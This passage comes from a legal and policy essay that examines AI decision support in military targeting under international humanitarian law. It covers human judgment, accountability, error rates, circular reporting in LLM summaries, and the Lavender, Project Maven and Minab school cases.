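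This shows who owes the duty, but not how much of the thinking they must do themselves. A commander can verify a target by sending a drone instead of flying over it in person. If people may fulfill a duty through an instrument, Jensen can accept that the duty binds humans and still hold that a machine may do the analysis. The argument from the phrase is weaker for the United States, Israel and Iran, because the customary rules that bind them lack it and address the parties to the conflict instead.

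Other words in the article support the ICRC's position more strongly. Civilian harm counts if it "may be expected", military advantage counts if it is "anticipated", and an attack must stop when a problem "becomes apparent". These words describe what someone has in mind before or during an attack. A computer can produce a forecast, but it is odd to say the attacker expected the outcome if no planner or commander has taken the forecast in. This argument isn't decisive, since people also say that a weather model expects rain.

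### Standards without an answer key

The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, whom Jensen quotes, gives a better reason to doubt that a machine could apply the rules. Terms such as "excessive" may be vague by design. The vagueness leaves room for context and expert judgment, and lets others contest a decision later, when the commander has to defend it from experience. A system that learns from examples needs precise labels, which are almost impossible to produce for these terms.

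Jensen treats this as a problem for engineers and for states' legal reviews of new weapons. Kurosaki adds that lawyers could adapt the "reasonable commander" standard to machines because it is not intrinsically tied to commanders.

These replies work better for some duties than for others. Questions of verification usually have a right answer. Site 417, the invented compound in the earlier example, either repaired missile launchers or did not, and investigators may be able to find out afterwards. Testers can therefore count a machine's errors on such questions and compare them with an analyst's. For proportionality, no later discovery would show whether eleven civilian deaths were excessive compared with the military advantage of destroying a radar station. Testers could compare the machine's answers with those of experienced commanders, but they would then be using human judgment as the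 standard, and commanders disagree with one another.

LLMs have changed this argument less than one might think. They can now contribute a fluent paragraph on why the expected harm is or is not excessive, but there is still no agreed way to mark that paragraph right or wrong. Jensen comes close to the same difficulty when discussing the choice between several objectives under Article 57(3). Jensen concedes that this choice "inherently requires judgment" and concludes that an autonomous weapon would have to be capable of making it correctly. For proportionality, at least, it is unclear what "correctly" would mean apart from what a conscientious person would accept. Jensen's reading is therefore persuasive for the factual parts of Article 57 but much less so for weighing lives against military advantage.

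### Who answers for a mistake

The other main argument for human judgment is that only a person can be held accountable for a violation. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, whose work Jensen discusses, add that accountability also guides people's behavior beforehand by setting expectations.

Jensen replies that responsibility has never rested only on the person who pulls the trigger, and borrows an example from Merel Ekelhof, who writes on military targeting. A fighter pilot is sent to bomb an enemy position in poor weather. A targeting cell, including a lawyer, has already reviewed the target. The pilot can't see it properly, has gathered no intelligence on it and has done no legal analysis, but trusts the briefing, the aircraft's computer and the bomb's guidance system. Such attacks are routine. In Jensen's view, the commanders who send an autonomous weapon into battle would be responsible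 for it in the same way, along with the people who developed, reviewed and approved it.

The example does not prove as much as Jensen's argument requires. The pilot did not need to make an independent judgment because the people in the targeting cell had already made one. Ekelhof concludes that control in military decisions is distributed among many people, which is a good reason not to focus only on the pilot, but not a reason to think that no one in the chain has to make the judgment.

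It is also unclear what Jensen's commanders would be answering for. Most crimes require intent, so the legal scholar Laura Dickinson, whom Jensen cites, expects that criminal law will often be unavailable in cases involving autonomous weapons. Dickinson looks instead to administrative inquiries, sanctions and reforms. These could improve an institution, but any sanction would be hard to justify against a commander who had no way of knowing that the file was wrong. Blanchard and Bruun point out that opaque software, and the number of people involved in building and using it, can make it difficult to trace how an output was produced.

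The need to hold someone responsible supports a requirement of human judgment only if it is unfair, and probably useless, to hold people answerable for decisions they had no real chance to make differently. That seems right, and it also means that putting someone's name on the approval isn't enough.

### When the machine only advises

Blanchard and Bruun explain that the user of an autonomous weapon makes the legal assessment before switching it on, and that this assessment may no longer hold when the weapon strikes. With decision support, the danger is that the person who must act on the output will become what they call a passive approver.

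In principle, AI targeting support is acceptable to both the ICRC and Jensen. A human makes the decision, as the ICRC requires, and the ICRC does not object to computerised analysis that informs it. Jensen would allow a machine to do more than this, and so has no reason to object.

A force accused of giving hollow approvals can rely on Jensen's argument only if the state has first established, through its review of new weapons, that the system itself can apply the precautions. The force might then say that an officer who added nothing did no harm, because the software did the analysis well. Blanchard and Bruun report that it is unclear how far the weapons review covers decision-support software. A force that classes its software as advice, and so never tests it as a decision-maker, can't present the software's analysis as the one the law requires. It needs a person who has actually made the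 judgment, on Jensen's reading as well as the ICRC's.

### What makes the decision the officer's own

Roff and Moyes write that someone who presses a fire button because a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise human control in a substantive sense. The ICRC says that users must be able to understand, challenge and disregard outputs, and must have enough time to deliberate. Human Rights Watch lists training, information, time and procedures.

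A decision is the officer's own if the facts that ought to change it could have changed it, and these requirements follow from that test. At Site 417, the relevant fact was the possible lease to a farming cooperative. For the report about the lease to change the outcome, the officer had to be able to find the report, weigh it against the summary on the screen, take the time to do so, and say no.

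*Knowledge of the basis* requires commanders to know which sources a claim rests on, how old those sources are, who last checked them and what sort of mistakes the software tends to make. They do not need to know how the model works, just as few could explain how a radar processes its signals. The Galić test requires reasonable use of the available information, and an officer who sees only "Missile repair depot, active" has a conclusion but almost no information to use.

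The *ability to doubt* an output requires something to compare it with. The ICRC suggests that systems should let users cross-check an output against another source, and considers it unlikely that relying on a single output could satisfy the law. The other source must also be independent, which the satellite caption at Site 417 was not, because its wording came from the database record. Without an independent source, as Human Rights Watch points out, the officer applies the law to a representation of the situation that the officer cannot test. Doubt can also trigger the legal presumption of civilian status, but if a summary omits the word "probable", the person who is supposed to act on the doubt does not learn of it.

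An officer needs enough *time* to open the record, ask the analyst a question and get an answer. Rereading the same summary for an hour would add very little. How long an officer needs will vary with the target.

*Authority to refuse* has to exist in practice as well as on paper. The ICRC refers to the "operational capacity to disregard outputs". An officer lacks that capacity if each rejection needs a written defence while an approval needs only a click, or if superiors treat a short target list as a sign of poor work. A refusal should also have some effect. If the software nominates the same building again the next morning without the officer's objection attached, a colleague may approve it.

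The duties are spread along the chain of command, and the four conditions can be too. If every commander had to meet all four alone, Ekelhof's pilot would be acting unlawfully, and so would much of any modern air force. A commander may rely on an analyst who has read the reports, just as the pilot relies on the targeting cell. But for each legal question, an identifiable person must meet the conditions and be able to pass any doubts to whoever can stop the attack. When an LLM has drafted the file, each person in the chain can easily assume that somebody else read the reports.

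No treaty lists these conditions. The ICRC presents its own version as measures that states should build into the design and use of such systems. The word "feasible" allows for less thorough checks under fire. The conditions are best understood as what the people bound by Article 57 need in practice to comply with it.

### Whether there is a duty to use AI

The most serious argument against insisting on human judgment is that it could lead to more civilian deaths if software makes fewer mistakes than people. A family living beside a target has more interest in whether the target is correct than in who checked it. People get tired, miss things and misread images, and Ney predicted that autonomous functions would make weapons more accurate and precise.

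The argument can go further and make using AI an obligation. It starts from Quéguiner's view that a party must use the most effective means reasonably available to it. The ICRC says that commanders and planners must assess all available sources of information, and accepts that well-designed decision support may help them do so. If a force has a tool that reliably finds reports its analysts would miss, such as the one about the lease, and running it takes a minute, the force would find it hard to explain how leaving it off was consistent with doing everything feasible.

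That reasoning seems sound, but it supports only a narrow duty. The duty applies only to a tool that the force already has and that does better at the particular task in conditions like those of the actual war. The staff must also perform better with the tool than without it, since even a good detector can make a unit worse if analysts stop looking for themselves. The duty is to add a source of information, and nothing in it allows a force to remove the people who would have checked. The same requirement to take "feasible" precautions could equally oblige a force to stop using a tool whose errors its staff cannot catch.

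Human Rights Watch calls for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions, partly because armed forces are adopting these systems faster than anyone can test them. If it is right about the testing, no force can yet show that it has a tool it would have a duty to use. If a force could show this, Human Rights Watch would need to justify the additional deaths that a moratorium would lead to.

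Software can make each attack more accurate and still put more civilians in danger if it also makes more attacks possible. Suppose a force carries out 100 attacks and 4 of them hit the wrong place. It then adopts software that halves the error rate and allows it to carry out 300 attacks, of which 6 hit the wrong place. IHL applies to each attack separately and sets no limit on the number of lawful attacks, so an advocate of the software could correctly cite the lower error rate, and a critic could correctly cite the higher number of errors.

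### The evidence from Somalia

There is very little public evidence of what happened to civilians when a force began to use AI in targeting. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for The Intercept and the monitoring group Airwars, tries to provide some by examining American strikes in Somalia. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), the version Airwars published, follows Katrina Manson's book in dating the arrival of Project Maven's software in Somalia to December 2017. That software was computer vision, and the military did not have LLMs in Maven until years later.

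The analysis compares the two years before that date with the two years after it. The counts come from Airwars' records of strikes that sources attribute to American forces. According to *Back Again How Airborne Strikes Against al Shabaab Further U.S. Imperialism* (2023), which used the same records, Airwars draws on American and Somali news media, military statements, Amnesty, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, answers to freedom of information requests, and Somali posts on Twitter. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), a summary of the analysis, gives the figures in the first three rows below, and the last row follows from them.

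| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in deaths corresponds to the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. That accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike for the other 19. The evidence that individual strikes became more harmful is fairly weak. One in seven of 64 strikes is only about nine strikes, and with so few cases, the difference between one in seven and one in five could easily be due to chance.

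The analysis includes no claim that Maven caused any of this, and the comparison cannot show it, because American policy changed at nearly the same time. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities, which removed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill noncombatants. ACLED, which collects data on armed conflicts, dates a dramatic escalation of American activity to July 2017, five months before Maven arrived. The administration also let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes, and private contractors took on a larger role. Any of these changes could have produced more strikes and deaths without any software. The "before" period is also an imperfect baseline, because its last nine months fall after the reported rule change.

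Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* says that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019. If the way reports were collected changed in 2019, the change came partway through the "after" period, and a more thorough search would by itself raise the count. The largest gap in the records is that the Pentagon keeps secret which strikes used AI. A useful study would compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes that did not, under the same rules and in the same months, but only the Pentagon could supply the data.

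The Somalia figures therefore make it harder to treat the claim that AI spares civilians as established, though they do not refute it. Shabibi finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. When The Intercept and Airwars put questions to Palantir, a spokesperson replied that the company's technology was critical to protecting civilians, but Bot Mutiny's summary of that reply includes no data. Shabibi also notes that one would expect strikes to increase if Maven worked as intended, since its purposes included finding more targets and speeding up the targeting cycle.

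One strike for which Maven's role is public took place in Syria in October 2019, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. As Shabibi recounts from Manson's book, Maven's software detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor named Barakat later told NPR that he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. His friends died and he lost an arm. The software worked as intended, but detecting a vehicle does not establish who is in it. The American military rejected Barakat's claim and has not released the results of a second review.

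## Verifying that a target is a lawful one

A force can attack the wrong target for several reasons, and each needs its own check. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) divides the duty to verify into three stages. *Legal qualification* means deciding which kinds of people or objects the force may attack. *Classification* means deciding whether a particular person or object is one of those kinds. *Identification and location* means making sure that the person or object about to be hit is the one the force chose.

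NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 because planners had mistaken it for another building, not because anyone had decided that an embassy was a lawful target. Wolf cites the case to argue that Article 57 covers all three stages, since careless identification would otherwise undo careful legal work. The committee that reviewed the bombing for the ICTY prosecutor also held that commanders must direct their forces to use available technical means to identify targets properly.

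AI makes the last stage, locating the target, harder to overlook. A soldier who sees an enemy uniform classifies and locates the wearer at the same time. When software picks a name out of phone records, the force has a suspect but must still find that person later, usually by a different method with its own errors.

### Legal qualification

A force can judge targets lawful individually ("this bridge") or as a class ("active members of armed group X"). An error about a class is more dangerous because it exposes everyone who fits the description to attack.

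Wolf wrote in November 2025 that states did not appear to be using AI for this stage or planning to. The Brennan Center later wrote that the Pentagon had reportedly used AI to evaluate whether targeting was legal, so this may be changing. An LLM can help by collecting the treaty text, the rules of engagement and earlier legal opinions. But the law is disputed on whether an armed group's accountants are members whom the force may attack, and a more accurate model would not settle that question. A commander has to decide it, with a lawyer's advice.

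A target class can also change without anyone deciding to change it. In *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, Abraham (2024) quotes a source who worked with the team that trained Israel's Lavender system. The source said that the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom the source did not consider militants, and that the team used "Hamas operative" loosely enough to include civil defence workers. Software trained this way looks for people whose communications resemble those of civil servants and rescuers. A lawyer could approve the class "members of Hamas's military wing" while the software searched for a much wider one. Catching this mismatch requires someone with legal training to read the labelled examples as well as the written definition.

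A tool can also sort potential targets accurately without establishing that they are lawful. Human Rights Watch (2024) describes the Gospel, an Israeli tool that lists buildings to attack. According to media reports, its categories included the family homes of suspected militants and "power targets", civilian structures attacked to shock the population into putting pressure on Hamas. If those reports are correct, putting a building in the right category would not have made it a military objective.

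### Classification by resemblance

Sometimes the software can look for the thing that makes someone a target, as in Wolf's example of a person carrying munitions for an armed group. More often it looks for a *proxy*, a sign that tends to go with being a target. Soldiers are targets because they belong to the enemy's forces, so even a uniform is a proxy, though a very good one.

Where fighters wear no uniform, software can combine many weak signs into strong evidence. In Wolf's illustration, someone who shows all of ten signs has a 90 per cent chance of being a lawful target, and someone who shows nine has an 80 or 75 per cent chance, depending on which is missing. A sign that the person is not a target can cut the figure to 0.1 per cent. AI can make such estimates for millions of people at once, which no team of analysts could do.

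False positives, meaning civilians whom the software flags as targets, arise in two ways. The software may misread its data, which engineers can fix, or it may read the data correctly and flag someone who shows the signs for an innocent reason. For example, a man who changes his phone every few months may be a militant, or he may keep breaking his phones. Fixing bugs does not prevent this second kind of error, and biased training data makes it worse. If most of the known fighters in the data belong to one ethnic group and most of the civilians to another, the software may learn to treat ethnicity as a sign of being a fighter. It will then make many mistakes in a town where the civilians belong to the fighters' group.

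Someone also has to decide how closely a person must match the signs of a target before being flagged as one. Suppose, as Wolf does, that 99 per cent of the people who show every sign are targets, but only half of all targets show every sign. Requiring a full match would miss half the targets. Accepting a 90 per cent match would find more of them but also flag more civilians. Because this is a choice about how many civilians to endanger, a commander should make it, knowing the error rate at each setting.

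Wolf lists measuring the rate of wrong nominations as the first available precaution. If 2 in 10 nominations are wrong, halving the errors spares one civilian for every 10 nominations. If 1 in 100 is wrong, halving the errors spares one civilian for every 200, and a burdensome extra check is harder to justify. Wolf holds that a check is feasible when its humanitarian benefit outweighs its military burden. This goes somewhat beyond the settled definition of feasibility, which does not say that attackers may skip a practicable check whenever the burden is greater than the benefit.

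A human reviewer can catch false positives by checking whether the result seems right given the data the software used, which Wolf calls a plausibility test. The reviewer can also check for a sign that the software did not use. Wolf doubts that anyone could retrace a calculation over the many signs the software uses in the time a military operation allows. Even if someone could, new evidence would usually be more useful than rechecking the same data.

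### Why accurate software can produce an inaccurate list

In a hypothetical area with 1,000 military buildings and 99,000 civilian ones, a system that finds 90 per cent of the military buildings and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of the civilian ones would list 900 military buildings and 990 civilian ones.

| | Military | Civilian | Share of the list that is military |
|---|---|---|---|
| All buildings | 1,000 | 99,000 | 1% |
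| Flagged by the system | 900 | 990 | 48% |
| Left after an independent check | 855 | 99 | 90% |
| Left after a check that reads the same faulty record | 855 | 990 | 46% |

The independent check passes 95 per cent of the true nominations and 10 per cent of the false ones. It removes 891 civilian buildings from the list, along with 45 real targets. If the false nominations all come from errors in an old database, and the checker consults the same database, the checker finds the same errors and passes all 990 false nominations. The list is then slightly worse than before, because the check has removed only real targets. If only half of the false nominations come from the shared database, and the check catches the rest at its usual rate, about 61 per cent of the final list is military.

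The same calculation can be done with odds. The odds that a building is military start at 1 to 99. The system is 90 times as likely to flag a military building as a civilian one (90 per cent against 1 per cent), so a flag raises the odds to 90 to 99, a little under even. The independent check is 9.5 times as likely to pass a military building as a civilian one (95 per cent against 10 per cent), so a pass raises the odds to about 8.6 to 1. A check that passes 95 per cent of true nominations and every false one would instead multiply the odds by 0.95.

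An error rate means little until one knows what it is a percentage of. In this example, the software wrongly flags 1 per cent of civilian buildings, but 52 per cent of the buildings on its list are civilian. Wolf's error rates are of the second kind, while a company selling a detector might prefer to advertise the first. The share of the list that is wrong also depends on where the force uses the system. In a garrison town with 1,000 buildings, half of them military, the same software would flag 450 military buildings and 5 civilian ones, so 99 per cent of the list would be correct. A test there would reveal almost nothing about how the system performs across a province.

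### Maven's early scores

Project Maven's computer vision models show how hard it is to interpret real accuracy scores. A week after combat trials began in December 2017, the algorithm could identify people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. But *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's (2026) review of Katrina Manson's book, reports that special operators in the early Somalia deployment found the software useless and disconnected it. Even after they began to find some use for it, more than half of its detections were wrong.

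These accounts need not conflict. A model can recognise most of the vehicles it scans and still be wrong in most of its alerts if almost all the ground it scans is empty. The accounts may also reflect different places and different ways of measuring accuracy.

Air Force Times reports that the 60 per cent score mentioned earlier, with its steep drop in bad weather, comes from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Performance also fell when the location changed. *Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book, reports that models with a 70 per cent success rate in Afghanistan dropped to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. In Ukraine, the models struggled with snow and with tanks whose turrets had been blown off.

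These results are out of date, although Air Force Times still reported the 60 per cent figure in the present tense in 2026. In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says that engineers retrained the models for Ukraine, sometimes overnight. According to Kraus, American staff using Maven later passed Ukraine as many as 267 possible targets in a single day. The old scores are therefore not a sound basis for estimating how Maven performed in Iran.

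Evidence about later performance is patchier. Manson said in March 2026 that automatic target recognition on board drones had not been successful, although the algorithms could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper 2026) reports a Pentagon official's figure for the number of users that September. That figure shows that the military finds the system useful, which is some evidence of quality, but people also use Maven for much besides detecting objects. To judge whether a force is verifying its targets, a lawyer would want to know what share of target nominations is wrong in the current theatre and season.

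### When several sources are really one

The arithmetic depends on the checker knowing whether a second source is independent. In practice this is hard to tell, and an LLM can make it harder.

The 2019 database entry for Site 417, the invented compound discussed earlier, reads "probable repair depot for missile launchers". Analysts could have copied that line into a regional survey in 2021, and from there into a 2023 briefing. An LLM asked what is known about the site might then retrieve all three documents and write, "Multiple reports between 2019 and 2023 identify the compound as a missile repair facility." Every word can be defended, but all three documents rest on one analyst's guess from 2019, and nobody has checked the site since.

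Counting copies of the same record as independent confirmation can make a target seem far more likely to be military than it is. Suppose the system nominates a building that has a 48 per cent chance of being military. An officer finds three documents that support the nomination and treats each as an independent check of the quality assumed above. Multiplying the odds by 9.5 for each document raises the probability to 99.9 per cent. If all three documents repeat the record that misled the system, they add no evidence, and the probability is still 48 per cent.

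Intelligence staff have long had to deal with circular reporting, in which reports copy from one another. A careful reader can often spot it because the copies share an odd phrase or a misspelt place name. An LLM removes these clues when it paraphrases. It can also make a lack of new information look like consistency over time, as it did for 2019 to 2023.

The remedy is to count observations instead of documents. LLMs could be good at this. A force could have one group the reports that come from the same observation and flag any claim it cannot trace. This would work only where earlier staff had recorded where the information came from, and someone would need to check the grouping against a sample of the originals.

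In the remaining cases, a person can ask whether the evidence would look any different if the place were civilian. Fresh video of technicians lifting a launcher onto a trailer would, but an image of three blurred trucks outside a warehouse would look the same, however recent it was.

### Lavender

Lavender is the best-known case of classification by resemblance, but the facts are in dispute. Abraham's account relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. Fortune (2024) repeated the claims but said it could not verify them.

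According to those officers, Lavender learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak it marked 37,000 people. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred of its selections and found that about 90 per cent were correct. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. Before a strike on a suspected junior militant, the only thing officers had to check about the target was whether he was male, since neither group's military wing included women. One officer, whom Abraham calls B., spent about 20 seconds on each target and claimed to have added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval".

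The 90 per cent figure came from a sample of people already on the list, so it is the share of nominations that were right and needs no adjustment for how rare militants are. If it held for all 37,000, about 3,700 were wrongly marked. That is 10 per cent of the list but less than 0.2 per cent of Gaza's 2.3 million people, which shows again how a tiny error rate across a population can become a large one on a list.

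There are reasons to think the true figure was worse. The staff checked for "affiliation with Hamas", which also ran ministries, so some of the people counted as correctly identified may have been protected by the law. The score also applies only to the threshold in use at the time, and B. said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold". At lower thresholds, the system began to mark police and civil defence workers. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that there has been no indication of a process for correcting the model while it was in use.

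Checking that a target was male added new evidence, but the only mistake it could detect was a woman on the list, who would then be removed. Every man whom the software had wrongly marked would still pass, so for those men the check was no better than rereading the same faulty record.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects this account. In its reply to *The Guardian*, it denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". A longer statement, IDF (2024), updated in October 2026, says that an analyst must independently examine every proposed target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and a commander then makes the final decision. It adds that a person's inclusion in the database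 can never be the sole basis for an attack.

The denial about prediction is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by the head of data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency. The officer described a machine-learning tool, first used in Gaza in 2021, that ranks people by their resemblance to known militants. Human Rights Watch believes the tool was either Lavender or built on the same technology. The method, called positive-unlabelled learning, starts from a set of suspected militants and a much larger set of people nobody has classified. Because the training data contain no confirmed civilians, the developers cannot directly count how often the tool mistakes a civilian for a militant. They must estimate that rate or check results by hand.

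The lecture does not settle whether analysts did their job. The lecturer also stressed that people take the decisions. The written procedures show what the IDF requires of its analysts, while Abraham's sources describe what they say happened under pressure in the first weeks of a war. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) observes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. Records of how long analysts spent on each file, and how many they rejected, would help considerably to resolve the dispute.

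### A score and the rule on doubt

The rule on doubt in Article 50(1) sets no percentage, so it does not settle whether the reported 90 per cent accuracy was enough. The rule cannot mean that any doubt at all bars an attack, because then no one could ever lawfully fight an enemy without uniforms. A defender of the system could add that human analysts also make mistakes, and that recording an error rate does not increase it. One of Abraham's sources trusted the statistics more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days before.

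This is a fair point about people, but it does not justify stopping at the score. The 90 per cent figure is an average across the list, and the army also held intercepts and reports on each man that might have shown whether he had been correctly identified. The duty to do everything feasible to verify a target applies to each attack. A force can rely on the average for any doubt that remains after it has checked this evidence, but the average does not excuse it from checking where that is practicable. It is hard to see why a twenty-minute check would not have been practicable for a junior militant asleep at home, with no sign of an imminent attack.

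Changing the threshold is even harder to defend. Officers lowered it because they had run out of targets, but the evidence about the newly marked people was the same as the day before, when their scores had been too low for them to be marked. The level of doubt the law tolerates cannot depend on how many bombs remain unused.

An average also cannot replace examining individual buildings. A force that attacked everything on the checked list in the example would still hit 99 civilian buildings. Passing the check gives staff a good reason to examine a building closely. For a house or school, the final question is whether anything specific to that building overcomes the presumption in Article 52(3).

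### Identification, location and old information

Officers reportedly entered names from Lavender's lists into "Where's Daddy?", software that tracked those people and sent an alert when they entered their family homes, where the air force could bomb them. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the Israeli military uses a tool with this function, but not how the tool works. Abraham quotes an officer who, acting alone and unprompted, added about 1,200 people to the tracking system because the number of attacks had fallen.

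Software can follow thousands of people at once and detect a match within seconds, but it generally does this by following their phones. Human Rights Watch points out that people in a war zone often change numbers and devices, and that neither cell tower data nor a phone's GPS is accurate enough by itself to direct a precision attack. According to B., most of the mistakes happened because a Hamas member had given his phone to a son, an older brother or a stranger, who then died in his own house with his family. B. blamed these mistakes on Lavender, but in Wolf's terms many of them were errors of identification. The software could have been right that the phone's previous owner was a militant, so raising the threshold would not have prevented these errors.

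A useful check here needs a second piece of evidence of identity that does not depend on the phone, and a person able to delay the attack until that evidence arrives. B. recalled that it does not take long to tell a male voice from a female one, so the officers were evidently listening to people speak. Where the army had an earlier recording of the suspect, comparing the two voices might have caught the error that B. considered most common.

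The timing of verification also matters. Abraham reports that the intended target was sometimes not in the house when the bomb fell, because officers had not verified the information in real time. An alert is evidence about the moment it was sent, and how quickly it becomes outdated depends on the fact in question. A launcher can move in minutes and a phone can change hands in an afternoon, while a factory may make the same thing for decades, so a single time limit would not suit all intelligence.

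Databases often obscure the age of information because they record when someone last edited an entry, not when anyone last observed the site. An LLM's summary can obscure it too, because the text is new even if all the information in it is ten years old. Software could show the date of the last observation beside each claim and flag any observation older than the limit for that kind of fact. A person would then have to look again or drop the target. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) implies this requirement when it treats the outdated data behind the strike on the Minab school as a failure to take all feasible precautions.

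### Protected emblems

Attackers must also verify that a target has no special protection. The red cross, red crescent and red crystal mark medical and relief personnel, vehicles and buildings, but software will not detect these emblems unless it has been trained to. A detector trained to find trucks will label a marked ambulance as a truck. Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* reports that the emblems appear to be either missing from the data used to train military models or treated as background noise, and that the Pentagon does not specifically require targeting algorithms to recognise humanitarian workers.

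Aid workers also resemble soldiers in the data. They travel in convoys, sometimes in armoured vehicles, keep their supplies in guarded compounds, use radios and phones heavily, and stay in touch with armed groups to avoid being shot at. A classifier that scores movements and contacts could rate them as suspicious because of the steps they take to stay safe.

Just Security also discusses two strikes on people who had been loading water containers into cars. One killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, and the other killed a grandmother and three granddaughters in Lebanon in November 2023. The article suggests that algorithms trained to spot car bombs may have flagged both cars, but concedes that it is impossible to know. The suggestion looks wrong for Kabul, at least as regards Maven. Kraus reports that Maven did not assist in the strike, and that a member of the Maven team later claimed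 the software would have saved those lives. Nobody can test that claim either, but the strike does show that people can mistake water for explosives without an algorithm being involved.

The article proposes a pass/fail test in which a targeting algorithm fails if it recommends a strike when a protected emblem is present. Before using a system, commanders would also have to certify that its testers had taken account of the relief organisations working in the area. These demands are sensible, and testers can produce thousands of images to measure how often the software finds a red cross on a roof.

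Passing the test would not show that the software can detect an emblem at night, through smoke or from the side, and many relief organisations use their own logos. Unmarked clinics are protected too, so staff should never take "no emblem detected" as evidence that a building is military. When the software does detect an emblem, the nomination should stop until a person has reviewed it, because enemies sometimes misuse emblems and whether a site has lost its protection is a legal question. Detecting an emblem is of little use unless whoever can stop the attack is told. The World Central Kitchen aid convoy that the IDF struck in April 2024 was visibly marked.

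## The Minab school strike of February 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American missiles destroyed the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in the south of the country. More than 150 people died, most of them children. The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base, which was a lawful target. The building had once been part of that base, and American target records still listed it as a military site.

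The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so the public account depends on satellite images, survivors and officials who spoke anonymously.

### The building and its record

In the *New York Times* report *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*, Barnes, Schmitt and colleagues used satellite images to show that the building was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016. Nearby watchtowers were removed, three public entrances opened and a sports field appeared on the asphalt. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) reports that the wall was built in 2015 and the separate entrances were added between mid-2015 and early 2016. It is unclear exactly when the school opened.

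The school belonged to a network of more than 30 schools serving families with close ties to the Guard or other state institutions, according to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). Some pupils were children of officers on the base and others came from the town. Under the law of armed conflict, a parent's job does not make a child or a classroom a military objective.

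The American record did not reflect these changes. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains a database of potential targets, each with a number and an agency responsible for updating its entry. A person familiar with the process told the *Washington Post* that the agency responsible for this site was probably either the DIA or CENTCOM's intelligence staff. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a *Los Angeles Times* investigation, says the database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

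In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool that was not linked to the database staff use to develop targets. An American official told the Associated Press that the analyst had identified the building as a school, but that the people who developed the target did not know. Staff reviewed the building several times, but no one corrected the record.

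The Decoder also repeats a *New York Times* finding that the imagery behind the strike was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, three years after the new entrances appeared. The age of the imagery alone would not explain the mistake, since an analyst had spotted the change in 2019. Either nobody compared the imagery with earlier pictures, or somebody looked and saw only what the record had led them to expect.

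The neglect may have been widespread. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) describes a Sky documentary in which a former DIA analyst said internal rules required staff to revalidate developed targets every three to five years. The analyst said colleagues routinely warned that records had gone far longer without review, and their leaders considered the upkeep acceptable. This is one person's testimony, but it is consistent with Barnes and colleagues' report that the DIA had paid more attention to Iran's missiles, China and North Korea than to Iran's navy.

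The no-strike list was supposed to be a second safeguard. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the Pentagon office that had been updating such lists, and the work stopped, according to Wes Bryant, a former branch chief there. Bryant told the Associated Press that people in the Pentagon already knew the list was out of date.

### The strike and the death toll

Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9.40 that morning. Teachers in Minab started phoning parents to ask them to collect their children, and at 10.15 state media announced that schools were closing. The provincial governor said the school was hit at about 10.45, but witnesses place the strike later. A teacher who survived told reporters that the first missile hit at around 11.16, and a father said he arrived at 11.20 and was waiting at the door. Many parents had half an hour's notice or less.

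Eight munitions experts told the Washington Post that a video from the scene appeared to show a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting a building near the school. Neither Israel nor Iran has Tomahawks. Airwars (2026) counts at least two missiles on the school and a neighbouring pharmacy, while some reports give three.

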